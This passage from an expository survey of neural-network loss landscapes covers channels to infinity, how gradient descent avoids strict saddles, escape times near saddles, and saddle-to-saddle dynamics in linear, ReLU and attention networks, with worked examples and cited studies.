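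Without constant terms in the neurons, between 10% and 30% of the runs ended on such a segment. These runs were identifiable because at least two neurons had the same input weights, and networks of different sizes finished with exactly the same loss, since they computed the same function. Nearly all practical networks have constant terms, which remove almost all of these segments, so the segments are probably not a common obstacle, at least for networks like these. The lines of stationary points remain when constant terms are included, but they consist almost entirely of saddles.

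### Channels to infinity

Training from random weights can also enter the channels to infinity, in which two neurons' output weights diverge while their input weights become equal. The channels are parallel to split-neuron lines but may be far from them, because the other weights can change a lot after training leaves a line.

To see what the two neurons compute, let w be the average of their input-weight vectors, 2ε the distance between those vectors and Δ the unit vector pointing from one to the other. Write their output weights as c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). Their combined contribution is

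(c/2)[σ((w + εΔ)·x) + σ((w − εΔ)·x)] + (a/2ε)[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)].

The second bracket, divided by 2ε, is the usual numerical approximation to a derivative. As ε goes to zero with a and c fixed, the contribution becomes

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The last term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate, here σ′(w·x). With softplus activation, the gate is the logistic function, so the unit passes the linear signal for some inputs and suppresses it for others. A pair of ordinary neurons with finite weights generally cannot compute this exactly. If a = 1 and c = 0, the output weights are ±50 at ε = 0.01 and ±500 at ε = 0.001.

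The channels are flat because the loss differs from its limit by an amount of order ε², while the output weights grow as 1/ε. The slope of the loss with respect to these weights is therefore of order ε³, and it shrinks about eightfold each time they double. The largest Hessian eigenvalue grows as 1/ε², because a small change to either input vector now has a large effect on the output. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable once this eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent therefore cannot follow the channel much beyond ε ≈ √η, and stops near the entrance at what looks like an ordinary flat minimum.

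Martinelli and colleagues searched for channels in 4,420 small networks, all with constant terms. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons, and some had two or three hidden layers. The targets were a fixed test function and random functions of varying roughness. A run counted as entering a channel if three conditions held:

- The weights had a norm above 1,000.
- Two neurons had almost parallel input weights.
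- More than 90% of the size of the updates lay in the directions of the channel.

Training had a substantial probability of entering a channel on every type of target, and a higher probability when the target was rough. The probability also varied with the network's architecture. Channels appeared in every hidden layer of the deeper networks and sometimes involved more than two neurons.

Losses in channels were distributed much like those at finite minima, so a channel is not necessarily a bad place for training to finish. In one example with two neurons and no constant terms, the best solution lay at the infinite end of a channel, so no finite weights were optimal. The evidence that channels continue to infinity is mostly numerical. The solver never reached the end of one, and when Martinelli and colleagues repeatedly halved ε and let the other weights readjust, the loss kept falling as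 predicted. They expect large models to have channels too, but these experiments do not show how common channels are in such models.

Petzka and Sminchisescu had already proved that a sigmoid network with at least two neurons in every hidden layer has local minima at infinity for almost every finite data set. Those minima are spurious unless a constant function is optimal. The channels differ from these minima because their diverging weights let the network compute a useful new function.

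### Does width make training easier?

In experiments, wide networks reached a global minimum more reliably. Şimşek and colleagues generated targets with a four-neuron network and trained other networks to match them, each from 50 random starting points. Networks with five neurons reached a global minimum in only some runs, while networks with 45 neurons reached one in every run. In another experiment, with a different activation function, all 50 networks with ten neurons reached a global minimum. Each of their 500 neurons was either a copy of one of the four target neurons or part of an idle group.

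Embedding is a plausible reason for the 45-neuron network's success, since it can turn a narrow network's minimum into a saddle and gives global minima a growing share of the flat sets as the network widens. But the 45-neuron network still contains all the embedded stationary points of the five-neuron one. Training may succeed because these points have become easier to leave or because it no longer comes near them, and the success rates are consistent with either explanation.

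The speed of escape from a saddle depends on the size of the negative eigenvalues, so counting them is not enough to predict it. Suppose A has an eigenvalue of −1. Splitting the neuron into two equal copies gives one direction with curvature −0.5. Splitting it into 250 equal copies gives 249 directions, each with curvature −0.004. Near the saddle, gradient flow makes a small separation between the copies grow as e^(0.5t) in the first case and e^(0.004t) in the second. A wider network can therefore have many more escape directions at a saddle and still leave it more slowly. Widening does not always slow escape, because unequal splits can have stronger curvature, especially if some output weights are large and of opposite sign.

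The evidence that embedding helps is therefore stronger for where training ends than for how long it takes. Extra neurons can add a descent direction at a point where a narrow network would have stayed stuck, but the 500-neuron network still stalled at the one-neuron solution before descending further.

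## Do saddle points stop or slow training?

Gradient descent from random starting weights almost never converges to a strict saddle, but it can spend a very long time near one. The gradient is small near a saddle, so the weights move slowly there before eventually moving away. Someone watching the loss for a limited number of steps cannot distinguish this slowdown from convergence, in which the weights approach the saddle and never leave.

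The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² can do either. Under gradient flow, the sum of its weights changes at the rate

d(a + b)/dt = (1 − ab)(a + b).

If b = −a at the start, a + b stays at zero and the weights converge to the saddle at the origin. If training starts from (1, −0.999), a + b starts at 0.001 and grows. The weights pass within about 0.045 of the saddle, then move away and reach a global minimum. The starting points that converge to the saddle form a line, which has no area, so a random starting point has probability zero of being on it.

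### Why a random start avoids strict saddles

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that the same is true of any strict saddle under three conditions:

- The loss has continuous second derivatives, and for some constant M, moving the weights a distance δ never changes the gradient by more than Mδ.
- The step size is constant and below 1/M.
- The starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.

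The probability that gradient descent converges to a given strict saddle is then zero.

For a quadratic loss, each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the component of the weights along a Hessian eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Components with positive λ shrink and components with negative λ grow, so the weights reach the saddle only if every growing component is exactly zero at the start.

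For other losses, Lee and colleagues use the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. Close to a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent never leaves the neighbourhood all lie on a smooth surface with one dimension for each zero or positive Hessian eigenvalue. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the surface has fewer dimensions than the weight space and therefore has zero volume.

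A run that converges to the saddle may start far away, but it must reach this surface after some number of steps. With a step size below 1/M, each step is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so tracing a zero-volume set back one step gives another zero-volume set. The starting points that reach the surface after one step, two steps and so on therefore form a countable union of zero-volume sets, which also has zero volume.

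Networks do not quite meet these conditions. Lee and colleagues could rule out all the saddles at once only if there were countably many, but a network's saddles form continuous sets. The bound M also fails for the two-weight network, because the second derivative with respect to a is b², which has no upper limit. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to continuous sets of saddles and to losses without a global bound. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows steps up to 2/M if the points where the step has no inverse have zero volume and include no saddles. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers other methods, including block coordinate descent, which updates one group of weights at a time. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex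 Problems* (2020) proves a similar result for stochastic gradient descent.

All of these results require the saddle to be strict. Near the non-strict saddle of x² + y³, for example, gradient flow changes y at the rate −3y², so every starting point in the half-plane y > 0 converges to the saddle. The non-strict saddle of the three-weight network attracts only a set of starting points with zero volume, but showing this required a separate proof.

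### How long the toy networks take to leave the origin

The avoidance theorems do not say how many steps the escape takes. In the toy networks, we can calculate this by starting all the weights at the same small value ε. By symmetry they stay equal, and their common value w follows

dw/dt = w(1 − w²) with two weights, and dw/dt = w²(1 − w³) with three.

While w is small, the bracket is close to 1. With two weights, w grows as εeᵗ and reaches order 1 at about t = ln(1/ε). With three weights, 1/w falls from 1/ε at a rate of 1, so escape takes a time of about 1/ε. For a chain of N weights with N ≥ 3, the same calculation gives an escape time of about 1/((N − 2)ε^(N−2)).

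| Starting weight ε | Two weights | Three weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

One unit of time is 1/η steps of gradient descent. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the network with two weights needs about 700 steps and the one with three needs about 100,000.

Near the strict saddle, each step multiplies w by the same factor, 1 + η. Near the non-strict saddle the factor is 1 + ηw, so the smaller the weights are, the more slowly they grow. With three weights and ε = 0.001, w has only doubled by t = 500, and it reaches 0.1 at about t = 990, when the loss is still 0.499. Almost all of the improvement comes in the last 1% of the time, and the loss curve before that doesn't show how close the drop is.

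Only the small weights slow the escape. If the three weights start at ε, ε and 1, the first two grow exponentially, as in the two-weight network, and the escape time is again about ln(1/ε). The nearest saddle is then a strict one on a coordinate axis.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that this rule carries over to nonlinear networks of any width and depth with one output. Suppose that the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1. The time to leave the saddle at the origin is then proportional to

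- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- 1/(Γε^(r−2)) if r ≥ 3,

where Γ is the length of the average of yx over the data, a measure of how strongly the inputs predict the target linearly. Layers that start at scale 1 affect only the constant of proportionality, however many there are. The theorem requires Γ > 0 and a smooth activation function with σ(0) = 0 and σ′(0) > 0. This includes tanh but not the logistic function or ReLU.

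The proof relies on the layers growing together. With an activation function σ, gradient flow no longer keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers exactly constant. The difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a neuron. For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³ when z is small, so it is negligible while the signals are small. Rawal and DeWeese tested the rule in simulations with r from 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest ε, and the rule then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of ε.

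In their experiment with Adam, Achour and colleagues did not measure how escape time depends on the order at which the loss first falls. This theorem gives that dependence for the saddle at the origin, at least under gradient flow.

### Strict saddles in a row

Escaping a single strict saddle usually takes a modest amount of time, because the escape time grows only logarithmically as the starting distance shrinks. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that escaping many strict saddles in a row can take far longer, because waiting at one saddle can push the weights closer to the next.

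Suppose the loss near the first saddle is −x² + cy², with c > 1. Gradient descent with step size η leaves this saddle once x is large enough. Until then, each step shrinks y by a factor of 1 − 2ηc. Near the second saddle, the loss falls along y instead, so y must grow back to its earlier size, but each step multiplies it by only 1 + 2η. The total time to get past the second saddle is therefore at least 1 + c times the time to get past the first. If c = 3 and the pattern continues, getting past the tenth saddle takes at least 4⁹, or about 262,000, times as long as getting past the first.

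Du and colleagues joined such pieces into one smooth function of d variables with d saddles along the path. When gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, it stays a fixed distance away from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. The avoidance theorem still holds for this function, and gradient descent eventually reaches a minimum. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that functions of two variables can also cause exponential delays.

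Adding noise removes the delay. Perturbed gradient descent, which Chi Jin and colleagues had analysed earlier in 2017, adds a small random vector to the weights when the gradient is small, provided it has not done so recently. In the example, this restores y to roughly the size of the noise at every saddle, so each escape takes about the same time, and the total time is polynomial in d with high probability. In simulations with five and ten variables, the escape times of plain gradient descent grew by a fixed factor from each saddle to the next, while those of the perturbed version stayed roughly constant.

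The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which comes from sampling the training examples, may not be enough to escape saddle points quickly. Lee and colleagues point out that it often lacks the large variance in every direction that proofs of fast escape need. Du and colleagues expect stochastic gradient descent to take exponential time in the worst case unless its noise acts in all directions.

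Perturbed gradient descent is also not guaranteed to escape non-strict saddles. It is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is small and no Hessian eigenvalue is strongly negative, and the all-zero point of a linear network with three or more weight matrices meets both conditions.

### Modes learned one at a time

Linear networks also have saddles in a row, but training passes them much faster than in Du and colleagues' example. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations of gradient flow for one hidden layer when Σ_XX is the identity. A singular value decomposition writes Σ_YX as a sum of modes, each of which links one direction of the input to one direction of the output with a strength s. Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes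 then never interact, and each behaves like the two-weight network with a target of s:

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

If a = b at the start, the product u = ab satisfies du/dt = 2u(s − u). With u₀ as its starting value, the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st)/(e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at about t = ln(s/u₀)/(2s), so stronger modes appear earlier. For the data used earlier, with Σ_YX = diag(2, 1), the strengths are 2 and 1. If every a and b starts at 0.001, the formula gives:

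| Time | First mode | Second mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.49 |
| 3.6 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| 4.5 | 1.94 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 6.9 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss stays near 2.5, the value at the all-zero saddle. It then drops to about 0.5, the value at the saddle that computes diag(2, 0), and later to zero. The delays do not multiply here because the second mode grows throughout the first plateau, whereas in Du and colleagues' function the coordinate needed for the second escape shrinks during the first escape.

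A network that learns the modes in order of strength also misses most of the saddles. With ten modes and three hidden units, it passes saddles from only three of the 175 classes.

Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely matched simulations started from small random weights, although in that case the modes compete and learning takes somewhat longer. A tanh network trained on the same task behaved similarly, but they warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

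In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues asked when ordinary random weights lead to this kind of training. They compared the distances from the starting weights to the nearest saddle and to the nearest global minimum as the width m of the hidden layers grows. If the variance of the weights shrinks faster than 1/m, training starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. If it shrinks more slowly, the opposite is true, and the loss falls exponentially without plateaus. Xavier initialisation gives the weights between layers of width m a variance of 1/m, which is the borderline case.

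Jacot and colleagues then fixed the width and let the starting weights shrink to zero. They proved that gradient flow leaves the origin along a path that a network with one unit per hidden layer could follow, up to rotations of the hidden layers, and that this path leads to a saddle of rank one. The proof covers any depth, but for more than three weight matrices it shows only that this happens with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or a saddle connected to it.

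They conjecture that training continues from saddle to saddle, with the rank rising each time, until it reaches a global minimum or the weights go to infinity. In one of their experiments, a network with four weight matrices learned a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries, and its loss plateaued three times. The later steps remain unproved because the weights might approach the next saddle from a direction that does not lead to the expected path.

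### Depth can make the delay exponential

The escape time, 1/((N − 2)ε^(N−2)), grows exponentially with the depth N for any fixed ε below 1. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that training time can also grow exponentially with depth from standard starting weights, which are not especially small. Shamir's networks have one unit per layer, so the output depends on the N weights only through their product. One example is the loss (w_1w_2···w_N + 1)², which has no spurious local minima.

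Xavier initialisation gives each of these weights mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian weight like this has an average absolute value slightly below 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average absolute value below 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.00001. The derivative for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is tiny too. Shamir proved that gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in N, with probability approaching 1 exponentially fast as N grows. Nearly matching upper bounds show that exponential time is also enough.

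Starting every weight close to 1 does not solve the problem if the target is −1. The product starts positive and has to change sign. All the weights fall together, and by the time they reach 0.7, the product of 50 of them is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Progress almost stops before any weight becomes negative. Gradient descent starts far from the saddle at the origin but moves into the flat region around it.

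Wider networks can avoid this region. A product of numbers cannot change sign without passing through zero, but a product of matrices can change from one matrix to another without passing through the zero matrix. Shamir tested this with 25 × 25 matrices and a target of −I, using two to eight matrices and 50 runs for each setting:

| Starting weights | Steps needed as depth grows |
|---|---|
| Xavier | Exponential growth |
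| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25N)² | Exponential growth |
| Identity plus noise of variance 1/(25N) | No exponential growth |

The amount of noise therefore explains why the two near-identity starts gave different results. In further experiments with other losses, Shamir found that exponential delays were not particularly common.

Saxe and colleagues reported that linear networks that start from random orthogonal matrices have a learning time that does not depend on depth. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so signals keep their size as they pass through the layers. But with one unit per layer, every orthogonal weight is 1 or −1, and Shamir notes that gradient descent can then fail to converge if the product of the weights has the wrong sign. Du and Hu's theorem on very wide linear networks shows that sufficient width helps even with Xavier initialisation.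 Shamir's lower bound thus applies to very narrow networks and some unlucky combinations of starting weights and target, and does not show that deep linear networks are slow to train in general.

### From saddle to saddle in other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this account to convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their theory, a unit can be a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They start from Fukumizu and Amari's embedded stationary points and add invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. For example, on the manifold where two units have equal weights, the network behaves like one with fewer units. Training moves from saddle to saddle if it leaves each saddle near an invariant manifold on which the network has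 one more effective unit, then follows that manifold to the next saddle.

They derive two reasons why training from small weights might stay close to such a manifold. The first applies to linear networks, where all units grow fastest along the strongest mode. If the two strongest modes have strengths 2 and 1 and the weights start at about 0.001, the components along the weaker mode are only about 0.03 when those along the stronger mode reach order 1. All the weights then point in nearly the same direction, so the network acts like one with a single unit.

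In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in language models, each head's contribution is quadratic in its key and query weights, so heads that start with slightly larger weights pull far ahead. A simple model of this growth is dv/dt = v². If v starts at 0.001 in one head and 0.0009 in another, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is only about 0.009.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations:

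- Adding units barely changes the plateaus of a linear network, but adding heads to linear self-attention shortens them, because the largest starting values are then closer together.
- Making all the modes equally strong removes every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in linear self-attention.

Larger random starting weights also shorten the plateaus, because training then passes farther from the saddles. But training can still plateau even if it starts far from all saddles. For example, a linear network that starts with large low-rank weights plus a little noise is close to an invariant manifold and approaches saddles later.

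The theory does not cover every network. A tanh network with small weights behaves like a linear one at first, so its neurons align. But aligned neurons of different sizes do not form an invariant manifold, because tanh(2u) is not 2tanh(u). Zhang, Saxe and Latham conclude that such networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. They analyze the dynamics only for networks with one hidden layer, and their evidence for deeper ones comes from simulations.

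*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training first escapes the origin. Along the fastest escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which is a factor of two in layer 16. The deeper layers therefore tend towards rank one, though less strictly than in a linear network.

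Rawal and DeWeese found that when a smooth network with one output learns a target with several features, all the features emerge during the first escape from a saddle point. The target and the data determine their proportions in advance. The pattern of one plateau per feature therefore doesn't always hold for the first escape.

In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) proposed a "saddle-saddle-attractor scenario" for training on noisy targets. They trained two tanh neurons without constant terms on 100 noisy examples of 2tanh(x), a function one neuron can compute exactly. Over two million steps, the weights first stayed on a plateau, then moved slowly near those that compute the true function, and finally settled at a solution that also fitted the noise. Near the true function, the weights typically had one unstable direction, compared with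 two on the plateau.

Maleknia and Sato call the region around the true function a saddle, but they prove that the weights that compute that function exactly are almost never stationary when the data are noisy. The nearby stationary points probably come from the best single-neuron fit to the noisy data, which neuron splitting turns into a line of stationary points. The full scenario is a conjecture that they illustrate numerically. The scenario suggests that slow training near a saddle can be useful, because the network predicts new data best while it is there, and leaving the region lowers only the training loss.

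None of these studies tests whether current large language models pass near saddles during training. Their proofs and simulations use small networks, often with simplified attention. The closest evidence comes from mid-sized convolutional networks and vision transformers. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier reports that stepwise loss curves appeared in these models as researchers varied the starting weights or the strength of feature learning.

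A plateau in a language model's loss curve would not be enough to identify a saddle, since the gradient-flat regions that Frye and colleagues found, and the channels to infinity, can also slow training. A direct test would have to measure both the gradient and the Hessian during the plateau, and Granziol and Juarev's work suggests that model size need not prevent this. Zhang, Saxe and Latham also leave open which layers of a transformer would gain effective units at each step, and whether its skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, would let it start using whole layers one at a time.
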